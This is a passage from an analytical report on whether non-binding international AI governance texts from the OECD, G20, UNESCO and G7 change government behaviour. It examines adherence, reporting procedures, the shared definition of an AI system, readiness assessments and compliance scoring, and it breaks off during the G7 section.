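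Shelton's cases suggest that precision and follow-up matter more than legal force. If so, a non-binding text with a deadline for a specific task or a working reporting procedure should produce more action than a vague one, and possibly more than a vague treaty. The same promise should have less effect if another body repeats it without the reporting procedure. However, in the treaty meta-analysis, oversight without sanctions made no visible difference outside trade and finance, so states might file reports without changing their policies.

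If international texts mainly screen, meaning that the states that sign are those already likely to comply, then the governments that carry out a promise will be those that had the money and the plan before they signed. A government that loses interest will drop the text or decline to sign the next one, whether or not it is binding, and a change of ministers will predict conduct better than a change in wording. Screening is the hardest explanation to distinguish from a real effect of the text, since in both cases signatories have better records than other states.

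If states are influenced mainly by negotiating and signing together, their activity should cluster around summits and fade between them, whether the text is binding or not. They should also keep promises not to do something more often than promises to build something. That comparison needs care in AI, because states may be able to keep a promise of restraint, like the one Biden and Xi made in Lima, without changing their behavior.

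## The OECD Recommendation on AI and its G20 copy

If follow-up matters more than legal force, as Shelton's cases suggest, governments should act more on a non-binding promise when somebody checks on it. Two texts from 2019 come close to a test of this. On 22 May the OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI, which included a procedure for governments to formally accept it and an instruction to report on its implementation. Five weeks later, in Osaka, the leaders of the G20, then a forum of nineteen large economies and the European Union, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the same text. The G20 version has no acceptance procedure or reporting requirement. Comparing the two may show whether such procedures make any difference to a non-binding text, but it can't show whether treaties work better than soft law, because neither text is binding.

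### What an adherent accepts

The OECD's governing Council, where every member government has a seat, can pass Decisions, which bind all members that do not abstain, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. According to the notes in the current edition of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a recommendation is a political commitment, and other governments may expect that adherents "will do their best to implement" it. About 270 OECD legal instruments are in force, and the OECD (2025) describes the vast majority as not legally binding.

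More than fifty experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society prepared the AI text in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. A committee of government delegates, now called the Digital Policy Committee, approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it in May. Forty-two countries initially accepted it (AIhub, *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, 2019).

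The first half of the Recommendation sets out five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems: inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The second half recommends that governments invest in research, support the data and computing that AI needs, adapt their regulation, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally.

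Hardly any of the Recommendation is precise enough to check for compliance. Governments "should consider long-term public investment" in AI research, and they should review their regulation "as appropriate". A government that considered the investment and rejected it would still comply with the first provision.

The reporting clause of 2019 was much more exact. The Council instructed the committee to monitor implementation and report "no later than five years following its adoption", which meant by 22 May 2024. The committee's report is dated 24 April 2024, so the OECD met the deadline with four weeks to spare. But the clause assigned the work to a committee with a permanent staff and placed no demands on individual governments. Under UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, by contrast, member states themselves are expected to report. The OECD text gives nobody the power to find that an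 adherent has fallen short, and the committee that reviews the adherents consists largely of their own delegates.

Accepting the text takes little effort, as the EU's adherence shows. On 19 April 2024 the European Commission sent member states an information note about it. Four days later national delegations examined the text and raised no reservations, and officials put the matter forward for approval without debate, according to the Council of the European Union's *EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). By then the EU had finished negotiating its AI Act, so adherence required almost nothing it had not already decided to do.

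Governments may also adhere for reasons that have little to do with the principles, such as wanting to join the Global Partnership on AI. This intergovernmental group, which merged its work with the OECD's in 2024, admits new members only if they adhere to the Recommendation and pay €20,000 a year, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

### Two revisions and 48 adherents

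The Council has revised the Recommendation twice. The first revision, in November 2023, changed only the definition of an AI system. The committee approved the new wording on 16 October and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The second revision, on 3 May 2024, changed most of the principles. Ministers added language on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and asked for mechanisms to override, repair or safely shut down systems that behave in undesired ways. They also moved traceability and risk management into the principle on accountability.

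Parties to a treaty could hardly have changed an agreed text this fast, because under most treaties an amendment binds a party only once that party accepts it. The case fits well with Guzman and Meyer's theory that soft law suits rules that governments expect to outgrow. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a post on its AI site, makes the related argument that governments can adapt non-binding principles to local conditions at a manageable pace. Fast revision has kept the text up to date, which is a real benefit of the non-binding form, but it may or may not change how governments act.

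In 2024 ministers also rewrote the reporting clause. The next report is due by May 2029, within five years of the revision, and later ones at least every ten years. Ten years is a long gap for AI, since the first reporting period lasted only five and ran from GPT-2, which had trouble keeping a one-page story consistent, to GPT-4.

The number of adherents has grown slowly. By December 2023 there were 46: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The EU brought the total to 47, the figure in the OECD's (2024) press release on the revised text. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, and the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) lists it among ten adherents from outside the membership, which gives 48. An OECD overview page from 2026 still gives 47, probably because it omits Saudi Arabia.

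### How the OECD measured implementation

The committee based the OECD's (2024) implementation report to ministers mainly on a database of national AI policies. Since 2020 the OECD has asked an official in each participating government, the national contact point, to report new policies twice a year through a structured survey with fields such as budget and target group. Seventy jurisdictions took part, including many that had never adhered to the Recommendation. In December 2023 the committee added a questionnaire about difficulties in implementation and whether the principles were still relevant.

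The questionnaire went to the delegates of the working party that prepared the report, so officials were in effect assessing their own governments for a document they would then help approve. Few seem to have answered every part. One chart in the report, on the opportunities of generative AI, combines seventeen responses, and another, on the risks, combines seven. In the chapter on the questionnaire's results, the committee wrote of "most Adherents" and "some Adherents" without giving numbers.

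The main finding is that adherents are implementing the Recommendation. In January 2024, 41 of the 46 had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one. The database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from the adherents and the EU. The committee also reviewed the principles one by one and repeatedly concluded, in nearly the same words, that evidence "indicates progress by Adherents" in implementing them.

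Some of that evidence is older than the Recommendation. Under transparency, the committee listed a 2016 French law that requires openness about government algorithms, and the right to an explanation in the EU's data protection regulation, also from 2016. Both match the principle, so they count as compliance, but the 2019 Recommendation can't have caused them. The committee also cited bills, including Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which appears under several principles but died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

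In the year to June 2025, OECD committees reported on eleven recommendations, on subjects from pesticides to consumer credit. According to the OECD, the reports confirmed that the recommendations had improved outcomes. If all eleven reviews were positive, the positive verdict on the AI Recommendation is also weak evidence for that reason. In the same document, the OECD attributes the "high level of implementation" of its standards to good evidence, consensus, toolkits and periodic reviews. Consensus may explain much of it because a text that every member is willing to adopt is probably one that most of them already follow.

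The database has had one outside check, by Susan Ariel Aaronson, a specialist in digital trade at George Washington University. She reviewed it in August 2022 for *Building Trust in AI* (2023), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI. She found 814 entries from 61 countries and the EU, and 780 remained after she removed duplicates and about thirty blank entries. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of these programmes, but she could find only four evaluations. Of the other 44, three were still in progress, 27 had no link to an evaluation, eight linked to reports that contained no assessment, and most of the rest linked to dead or irrelevant pages. She judged the four evaluations useful and credible, though not completely independent.

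OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. Aaronson pointed out that some of the programmes had begun decades earlier. Staff also explained that some contact points list everything their government does and others much less. This was in 2022, and governments may have evaluated more of their programmes since. But the database mainly records what governments say they have started, and the 2024 figures come from it.

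### Eighteen initiatives against seven

The counts allow a rough comparison between governments that accepted the Recommendation and those that did not. The 46 adherents and the EU have 850 initiatives, or about 18 each. If all 47 are among the 70 jurisdictions, the other 23 have 170 initiatives, or about 7 each. On this measure, adherents are about two and a half times as active.

The obvious explanation is wealth, because rich governments run more programmes of every kind. The adherents include the United States, Japan, Germany and most of the other rich democracies. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, a table that Emily Tyler designed for Aaronson's study, lists Kazakhstan, Kenya, Morocco and Serbia among the other governments in the database in 2022. A fairer comparison would pair adherents with non-adherents of similar income, such as Egypt with Morocco.

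Reporting habits alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose every government in the database has 20 AI initiatives. If contact points in adherent countries report 90 per cent of theirs and contact points elsewhere report 37 per cent, the database will show 18 for each adherent and 7 for each other country. Such a difference in reporting is plausible because OECD members have long experience of filling in OECD surveys and their officials know the staff who send them. The unit of counting is also loose, since a national statute and an Australian scholarship scheme for doctoral students each count as one initiative.

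Saudi Arabia doesn't fit the pattern. In December 2024 the head of its data and AI authority said that the country ranked third in the OECD's database, behind the United States and the United Kingdom (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia ranks third in global AI policy review, behind US, UK*, 2024). The ranking presumably reflects the number of policies listed. Saudi Arabia did not adhere to the Recommendation until six months later, so the comparison above counts its initiatives among those of the less active group.

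Governments had started writing national AI strategies before the OECD had a text, which weakens the count of strategies as evidence that the Recommendation had an effect. That count looks more reliable than the count of initiatives because strategies are public documents and the share is high, at 41 of 46 adherents. But Canada and Japan published theirs in 2017, and France and Germany in 2018. In December 2018 the European Commission's coordinated plan on AI encouraged every EU member state to have a strategy by the middle of 2019. Twenty-four of the 46 adherents are EU member states, so more than half of the group had already been asked for a strategy by an organisation with far more influence over them than the OECD. Staff told Aaronson that most initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020. That timing fits an effect of the Recommendation, but it fits the Commission's request just as well, and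 many of the strategies published in those years must have been in draft before May 2019.

The OECD report mentions at least a dozen cases in which governments connected their policies to the Recommendation. Italy's strategic programme for 2022 to 2024 implements the principles, according to the Italian reply, and Korea put them into its strategy and its ethical standards. Lithuania used some of them. Denmark and Ireland wrote the principles into guidelines for public bodies, Israel drew on them for a draft policy on regulation, and the United Kingdom based the cross-sector principles in its 2023 white paper on them. This is more uptake than most declarations achieve. Showing that the Recommendation changed these policies is much harder, because its principles are so general. Almost any ethics guideline written in 2020 would have mentioned fairness and transparency even without the Recommendation.

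### The definition of an AI system, clause by clause

Exact wording is easier to trace than general ideas, and the most exact wording in the Recommendation is its definition of an AI system. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. Chatbots fit this definition awkwardly because they write text, which is not obviously any of the three, and much of what they aim at comes from training rather than from objectives a person defined. The November 2023 revision dealt with both problems. Within about six months of that revision, the EU adopted its AI Act and the Council of Europe adopted its convention on AI.

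| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | machine-based system | same | same | same |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
| How it works | no mention of inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
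| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | adds "content" | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 |
| Effect on surroundings | influences "real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | as OECD 2023 | "may influence", otherwise as OECD 2023 |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | as OECD 2019 | as OECD 2023 |
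| Learning after release | not mentioned | systems vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | as OECD 2023 |

The Council of Europe's drafters made almost no changes to the OECD definition. The EU's drafters moved autonomy and adaptiveness into the main sentence and made clear that a system can count as AI even if it stops learning once on the market. They kept the OECD's older phrase on autonomy.

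The Commission's April 2021 proposal defined AI differently, as software developed with any of the techniques on an attached list, from machine learning to statistical methods. The final Act has no such list, and according to a recital, the definition should follow the work of international organisations, to give legal certainty and help rules converge. The proposal shows roughly where the EU was heading on its own, but many governments disliked the list because it could have covered ordinary statistical software, so they would probably have dropped it even without the OECD. The wording that replaced it is very likely due to the OECD.

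Other international work also influenced the OECD definition. One purpose of the 2023 revision was, in the committee's words, "alignment with other international processes", which is why "real" became "physical". The committee approved the new definition less than two months before EU negotiators reached their deal on the Act, and nearly all EU governments were adherents and had delegates working on both texts. The OECD seems to have been where European governments, the United States, Japan and others agreed on wording that several of them would soon need.

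The United States borrowed the OECD's definition of AI before the OECD revised it in 2023. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", which is the OECD's 2019 wording. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both relied on that statutory definition in executive orders. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its staff adapted the same definition, left out "human-defined" and credited the OECD. The OECD's 2023 revision did not change the US statute, so its claim that its definition makes national rules compatible is a little too strong. The United Kingdom's 2023 white paper took the OECD's principles but defined AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and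 autonomy.

A definition sets what a law covers and leaves the duties to other articles, and the EU would have regulated AI with or without the OECD. The shared definition's effect on state behaviour is probably that similar laws now cover similar things, which is useful to companies that sell in several countries. The legal consequences come from the binding texts. A company whose product fits the definition faces no consequences under the Recommendation, but under the AI Act the same words help decide whether a supplier has legal duties and can face fines. In February 2025 the Commission had to publish guidelines that split the definition into seven elements and explain which simple programs fall outside it.

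### The adherents' complaint

Drafters could copy the definition because the OECD had finished it, but the principles needed more work. In the questionnaire, some adherents said their main challenge was "the difficulty in translating the values-based Principles into practical, actionable measures", which the committee attributed to how general the principles are. They also cited a lack of technical knowledge and money. They wanted detailed guidance for sectors such as health care and finance, and technical standards and certification based on the principles.

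Some adherents asked the OECD to set up mechanisms, with benchmarks, for monitoring and reporting on progress. The Council had ordered the committee to monitor implementation five years earlier, so this request suggests that at least a few governments did not regard the database as monitoring. One adherent thought more work might be needed to find out whether the principles are effective at all, particularly against the risks of the most advanced systems.

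Adherents that had acted on the principles had often produced more soft law. On human rights and fairness, the committee found that governments had issued mainly non-binding guidelines. Exceptions included the Dutch requirement that public authorities assess the effect of algorithms on fundamental rights and Canada's requirement that federal bodies publish an impact assessment before using automated decision systems. The committee also found that monitoring and evaluation of national strategies was still rare and that efforts to track AI's effect on the labour market were limited.

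The OECD has responded with more help in the form of an AI Policy Toolkit, which Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes as a non-prescriptive guide that lets officials search for examples from other countries. The toolkit could well be useful to a small ministry, but it also leaves every government free to decide what the principles require of it, which is the "self-serving autointerpretation" that Abbott and Snidal expect from soft commitments.

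American policy since 2024 shows how much freedom the Recommendation leaves governments. The committee's 2024 report repeatedly cited Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as evidence on copyright, workers' rights and the policy environment. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The United States remained an adherent, and no one at the OECD could formally object because the text has no complaints procedure. Trump probably did not breach even the political commitment, because governments "should review and adapt, as appropriate" their regulatory frameworks, and a government that repeals a rule to encourage innovation can say that it has done so.

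### The G20 copy

Thirteen of the G20's nineteen member countries had accepted the OECD text a month before the Osaka summit, so the G20 principles were the first commitment for only six: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Saudi Arabia has since adhered to the OECD text. The other five have not, although the OECD invites them to join.

The G20 has done very little with its text since 2019. Leaders reaffirmed their commitment to it at New Delhi in September 2023, citing it by title and year. Two months later the OECD Council changed its definition of AI to cover generative AI, but the G20 had no committee responsible for making a matching change. Academics score compliance with some G20 commitments each year, as they do for the G7, but the G20 never ordered a report on the AI principles, so it has no counterpart to the OECD's count of 41 strategies and 850 initiatives.

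Five of the six countries, or 83 per cent, have a national AI strategy, compared with 89 per cent of the OECD's adherents. With only six countries, one more or fewer would move the share by 17 points, so the difference is too small to matter. China's national AI plan dates from 2017 and already covered standards, regulation and ethical norms, according to a page in the OECD's policy database (*GAIIN*, now the OECD.AI Policy Navigator). India's government think tank published a national strategy in 2018 as a discussion paper. Russia adopted one by presidential decree in October 2019, four months after the Osaka summit, but Vladimir Putin had ordered the drafting early that year. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia followed in 2020. South Africa was slower and in August 2024 had only a policy framework. Having a strategy was evidently normal for a large economy by 2020, whichever text it had accepted.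 A 2022 survey of G20 members' strategies by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, covers China and India alongside Canada, France and Germany.

China has adopted more binding AI law than most adherents. Its regulators brought in rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022, on synthetic media in January 2023 and on generative AI that August, all before the EU's AI Act. The generative AI rules cite Chinese statutes as their legal basis, including those on cybersecurity and personal data. They define generative AI as technology that can produce text, images, audio or video, and use none of the OECD's wording. Nothing in this history suggests that the G20 principles caused China's rules. A committee of experts under China's science ministry had published the country's own AI governance principles in June 2019, days before the G20's Osaka summit.

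India shows how blurred the line between the two groups is. It has never adhered to the OECD Recommendation, but it belongs to the Global Partnership on AI and chaired it in 2024. By the OECD's account, the partnership and the OECD agreed that year to work together on AI that embodies the OECD principles. India also sent entries to the OECD database, as did China and Saudi Arabia. When the Indian government's think tank issued principles for responsible AI in 2021, it grounded them in the country's constitution, but their headings, including safety, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability, resemble the OECD's. The drafters might have had the G20 text in mind, or the OECD text, or neither.

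Russia comes closest to being a state that endorsed only the G20 text, and it is the least visible in the OECD database. Aaronson noted that it had reported no programmes to the OECD by August 2022. Russia nevertheless had an AI strategy and was funding it, so the missing reports reflect its relations with the OECD and are not evidence that it ignored the principles.

The comparison supports a fairly firm conclusion that governments did not need the OECD's machinery to adopt an AI strategy. It is much weaker evidence about the contents of those strategies, because the two groups are so different. Governments outside the OECD instrument include two of the world's largest states and an authoritarian power at odds with most OECD members, and they would probably have made different AI policy under any text. The database also can't separate the effect of the reporting procedure from the effect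 of belonging to an organization whose members already consult each other on subjects from tax to fisheries.

The two groups differ most clearly in wording. Congress, the EU and the Council of Europe adopted the OECD's definition, and their governments had representatives present when the OECD wrote or revised it. This is consistent with the idea that soft law works through officials who meet regularly, but also with drafters simply reusing text they have to hand.

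Saudi Arabia is the only country that has moved from the G20 version alone to the OECD one, so it offers a small before-and-after test. Its national data and AI strategy dates from 2020. According to the Saudi Gazette, it had also issued guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes, a framework for adopting AI and a data protection law before it adhered in June 2025. It joined the Global Partnership in February 2026. Its 2026 entries in the OECD database include a responsible AI policy and a set of principles for AI in the media. These might be a response to adherence, but they also look very much like what the same authority was producing before.

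## The UNESCO Recommendation and its reporting duty

Unlike the OECD, UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture) asks individual governments for reports. Its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted on 23 November 2021, is voluntary. But UNESCO's constitution is a treaty, and it obliges member states to put each new recommendation before their national authorities and to report on what they did about it. Unlike the OECD and G20 texts, the Recommendation therefore lets researchers test whether a legal duty to report makes governments act on advice they are otherwise free to ignore.

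### What the constitution requires

The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (UNESCO, 2022) lets the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, pass a recommendation by simple majority, while a convention, UNESCO's usual name for a treaty, needs two thirds. Under Article IV, each state "shall submit recommendations or conventions to its competent authorities", meaning the national bodies that could act on the text, within a year of the end of the session. Article VIII also requires states to report "on the action taken", at times and in a manner that the General Conference decides.

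Both duties are procedural. A government that submits the Recommendation to its parliament and reports to UNESCO that the parliament took no action has done everything the constitution requires. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, obligation is high for the procedure and absent for the substance.

States also risk little under the constitution by missing a report. Members lose their vote in the General Conference if they fall too far behind on their financial contributions, but not if they fail to report. The General Conference may also consider "analytical summaries" instead of the reports themselves, and a thin or missing report is easy to overlook in a summary.

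UNESCO describes the duty in softer terms than the treaty does. *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation*, a working document from before the negotiations, says that member states "are invited to apply" the norms in a recommendation and will be "invited to submit periodic reports", generally every four years. Counted from the 2021 session, the deadline for governments to submit the AI text to their authorities was November 2022. The first reports were due around the session in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in late 2025, and the next should follow in 2029.

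### What 193 adoptions are worth

The Recommendation's adoption by 193 states, often cited as its main achievement, is weaker evidence of each state's involvement than it seems. An expert group wrote the first draft in the spring of 2020, and UNESCO sent a revised version to governments that September. UNESCO (2021) recorded written comments from 48 member states and two observers, so about three quarters of the membership sent none at that stage. Later, 102 member states took part in the negotiations. The General Conference then adopted the text by acclamation, without a recorded vote.

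Countries do not sign UNESCO recommendations, although *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes the Recommendation as signed by 193 countries. A government became one of the 193 by not objecting, even if it had never read the draft, whereas a country outside the OECD has to ask to adhere to the OECD's principles.

The voluntary Recommendation says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring and mass surveillance purposes". IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that week that some member states are known to use AI for such surveillance. China, which runs one of the world's largest camera networks, also adopted the text. In a treaty, the same sentence would have forced such governments to change their practice, to argue that their surveillance was not "mass" surveillance, or to stay out. Many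 would probably have stayed out. Near-universal adoption is therefore poor evidence of what governments meant to do, since they could accept the wording without being bound by it.

Much of the rest of the Recommendation is as loose as the OECD's principles. It asks states and companies to take "appropriate measures" to monitor AI systems throughout their life cycle, and the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) objected that those measures would first have to be explained. Such wording weakens the reporting duty, because a state can truthfully report almost any action as an appropriate measure.

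The Recommendation has had some uptake. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that Latin American and Caribbean governments expressly aligned themselves with UNESCO's principles in the Santiago Declaration of 2023. But that declaration is also non-binding, and UNESCO helped organise the meeting that produced it.

### Reports and readiness assessments

In a submission for a UN meeting on science and technology in November 2025, UNESCO (2025) offered as evidence of implementation that its Readiness Assessment Methodology "is currently being implemented in over 70 countries", but gave no figure for the reports that Article VIII requires. The omission proves little by itself, because UNESCO's staff drafted the submission shortly before the Samarkand session and its subject was science policy. It still matters because, if a duty to report works through reputation, other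 governments and the public need to see easily who reported and who didn't.

The readiness assessment is voluntary. Member states had asked for a tool to help them identify where they stood, and UNESCO launched it on 13 December 2022 in Prague. A team works through questions on a country's laws, society, science and education, economy, and infrastructure, holds a national consultation and writes recommendations for the government. The legal questions cover whether the country has a national framework for sharing data and whether it has signed the Open Data Charter. In Kenya, the assessment found that 17 per cent of the rural population and 44 per cent of the urban population had internet connections, and that most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi.

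"Being implemented" covers both countries that have finished and countries that have just held a launch event, and the UNESCO submission does not separate them. It mentions insights from 28 assessments in Africa. Outside Africa, UNESCO or the governments concerned have published or presented results for at least Chile, Indonesia, Bangladesh, Cambodia, India, El Salvador and Uzbekistan. If all 28 African assessments had also produced results, which the submission's wording leaves unclear, a rough estimate would be about 35, or half of the 70.

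### Who pays, and who does the work

The same submission lists the funders of the assessments. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, paid for them in three rounds of four, five and six countries. Japan's government paid for six pilots, twelve more countries and then another six, mostly in Africa and small island states. The European Commission's development department supports work in 18. These add up to 57 of the "over 70" participating countries, or about 80 per cent. The true share could be lower because some countries may appear under two funders, but outside money clearly paid for most of the programme.

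Outsiders often do much of the work on these assessments. Chile was the first country to publish a final report. According to the Chilean site indicelatam.cl, a local consulting firm, Foresight, carried out the assessment in under a year under a UNESCO contract, with help from the government. In Ukraine, UNESCO launched the project with another consultancy, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*. A finished assessment therefore shows that a ministry cooperated, but it is weaker evidence that the ministry would have spent its own money or staff on the job.

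All of this fits technical help better than legal duty. Article VIII applies to every member equally, so if it were driving the work, the assessments should be spread across rich and poor countries alike. They are instead concentrated where a donor pays. (This is partly by design, because UNESCO built the tool for governments that lacked the capacity to assess themselves.)

*Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), by the UN Development Programme (UNDP), draws on 26 national AI assessments that UNDP completed between 2024 and 2026, with ten more under way. UNDP did them in response to government demand and its own priorities in each country, although it has no recommendation on AI ethics and no constitutional reporting duty behind it. Governments might well have accepted a similar offer from UNESCO even if the General Conference had never adopted the Recommendation.

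The Recommendation probably still deserves some of the credit. It gave UNESCO's staff a mandate and a common set of questions, and it gave donors something specific to fund. UNESCO says the monitoring chapters and the two assessment tools distinguish the text from other international instruments. (The second tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, examines individual AI systems.) A declaration by heads of government, with no organisation to look after it, would have had more trouble producing results on this scale. But that advantage comes from having a secretariat and doesn't depend on whether reporting is a legal duty.

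### What changed in Chile, Cambodia and El Salvador

Chile is UNESCO's favourite example. After its assessment, according to the submission, the country passed a cybersecurity framework law that set up a national agency, and worked on a technical standard for open data, a strategy for managing public data and a relaunched open data portal.

The cybersecurity law is the most impressive item but has the weakest connection to UNESCO's assessment, because the bill reached Chile's Congress in March 2022, nine months before UNESCO launched the methodology. The data measures are more likely to have resulted from the assessment, which had found poor coordination between ministries over data quality and governance. A common standard for publishing data directly addresses that problem. Still, the timing is only suggestive, because Chile was already keen. It had published a national AI policy in October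 2021, a month before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, and a government that volunteers to go first would probably have done more anyway. The AI bill that Chile's government proposed in May 2024 sorts systems into tiers of risk, which is much closer to the EU's AI Act than to anything in UNESCO's text.

Cambodia had less in place when it was assessed. It had no finished national AI strategy, and its laws on data protection and cybersecurity were still in preparation, according to the entry in the OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). It has since worked on a strategy for 2025 to 2030, and the United Nations University (UNU) reports that its AI network made "substantive contributions" to that strategy. This kind of case may be more promising, since a small administration with little to build on has the most to gain from outside experts. But the strategy and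 the assessment overlapped in time, and several international bodies were advising the government at once, so it is hard to credit either to the Recommendation.

In El Salvador, the assessment mostly recorded existing measures. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* reports that it listed data protection and cybersecurity laws among the country's strengths. UNESCO carried out the assessment with the national AI agency, whose own policy was under review, which made a harsh verdict less likely.

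A good assessment result is valuable to a government in itself. Uzbekistan hosted the General Conference in 2025, where a UNESCO expert presented the country's assessment. xs.uz's *Uzbekistan's AI implementation and development strategy reviewed* describes the findings alongside a presidential decree on AI and the country's "systematic reforms".

### Two outside indexes

The closest thing to an independent check is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center on AI Governance, a research group led by Rachel Adams, produces with researchers in each region. According to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the index's 38 indicators draw on the Recommendation's principles and policy areas. The indicators cover most of these, but not health or international cooperation. The index's data and scoring are independent of UNESCO, though its standard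 is not. None of the indicators covers whether a government reported to UNESCO.

The 2026 edition covers 135 countries and evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The average score is 35 out of 100. Financial Nigeria reports that the researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases overall and 45 per cent in the Global South. In the Global South, 88 per cent of policy frameworks had some content on responsible AI, but 78 per cent of those were non-binding. The weakest area, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, was governments' own use of AI in public services, which a ministry could fix without regulating companies.

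Adams concludes that governments need "enforceable obligations", but the scores can't establish whether she is right. Part of each country's score comes from conditions such as the rule of law, affordable devices and cybersecurity, which rich countries tend to have regardless of what they have agreed to. Enforceable AI rules are also more common in rich countries, above all in the EU.

The 2024 edition was more favorable to UNESCO. In it, the Global Center on AI Governance (2024) called UNESCO's efforts "key in building country-level capacity". It also found that only 24 of the countries it assessed had a government framework addressing gender and AI, although the Recommendation has a chapter on gender. Comparing the two editions might have shown whether countries with a readiness assessment improved faster than similar countries without one, but the researchers changed the indicators and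 the scoring between editions.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, publishes a second index, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025). The index has taken implementation of the Recommendation into account since its 2022 edition, which covered 75 countries. CAIDP also campaigns for the international AI treaty, so it has a stake in whether binding form matters.

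### The United States, in and out

The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018, followed the negotiations on the Recommendation as an observer, and was not a member when the General Conference adopted it. It rejoined in July 2023, but whether it must report on the Recommendation is unclear. A returning state only has to accept the constitution again, not each earlier recommendation, and the year for submitting this one to national authorities ended in November 2022. Article VIII could mean that a returning member must report like any other, or that the duty covers only states that had to submit the Recommendation in the first place. The constitution allows the General Conference to send such disputes to the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal, but few governments would think this one worth a case.

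On 22 July 2025 Donald Trump's administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again. The State Department's spokesperson, Tammy Bruce, said that membership was "not in the national interest of the United States" (Michigan Public, 2025). *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) lists the stated reasons as Palestine's admission as a member, "divisive social and cultural causes" and UNESCO's focus on the UN's development goals, none of which concerned AI.

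A state's withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after it gives notice. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) gives the date for the United States as 31 December 2026. The United States was therefore still a member when the first reports fell due, but it will have left before the second round. Until then, its obligations under the treaty are mainly financial, because a departing state still owes its contributions. Losing the US contributions, about 8 per cent of UNESCO's budget, will strain the organisation's staff. The programme can probably continue without them, because a foundation, Japan and the European Commission fund most of the readiness assessments.

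## G7 leaders' communiqués and their compliance scores

The G7 is a yearly meeting of the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. It has no constitution or permanent staff, and unlike UNESCO's members, its governments have no duty to report on their promises. Since 1996 the G7 Research Group, an outside network of students and scholars run from the University of Toronto, has scored how far each member kept a selection of the promises in the leaders' texts.

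In *G7 AI Governance*, the group's director, John Kirton (2025), reported that compliance with the G7's AI promises averaged 92 per cent, against 78 per cent for promises on all subjects since the summits began. He inferred that what leaders promise together "their governments then do back home". But the scores measure whether governments did what was promised, not whether the promise caused them to do it, and the AI average rests on only four promises.

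### How coders find a promise

Coders follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). They count a statement as a commitment if it is discrete, precise enough to measure, politically binding and about the future, and if it commits the members themselves. Many cases depend on the verb. "Will", "pledge" and "intend to" signal a commitment, while "welcome" and "urge" do not. "Should" usually counts, although drafters of international texts often choose it to avoid a legal duty.

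Coders usually count a list joined by "and" as several promises. At Charlevoix, Quebec, in 2018, leaders committed to involving women, underrepresented populations and marginalised individuals in developing AI, and the coders recorded three promises. The number of AI promises recorded for a summit therefore depends partly on how the drafters structured their sentences.

The G7 Research Group counted 148 promises at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, and scored 20 because it can't score them all. It aims to choose at least one from each document and two from each of the summit's main themes. It can then favour promises that a government can keep within a year and for which reliable information exists. These rules are sensible for volunteers with a deadline, but they probably favour promises that are easy to keep, or at least easy to document.

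### One AI promise, scored

At the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, G7 leaders said that they "will work" towards AI that promotes inclusion and gives people equal chances in employment. This counts as a promise because "will" refers to future action and the leaders were speaking for their own governments.

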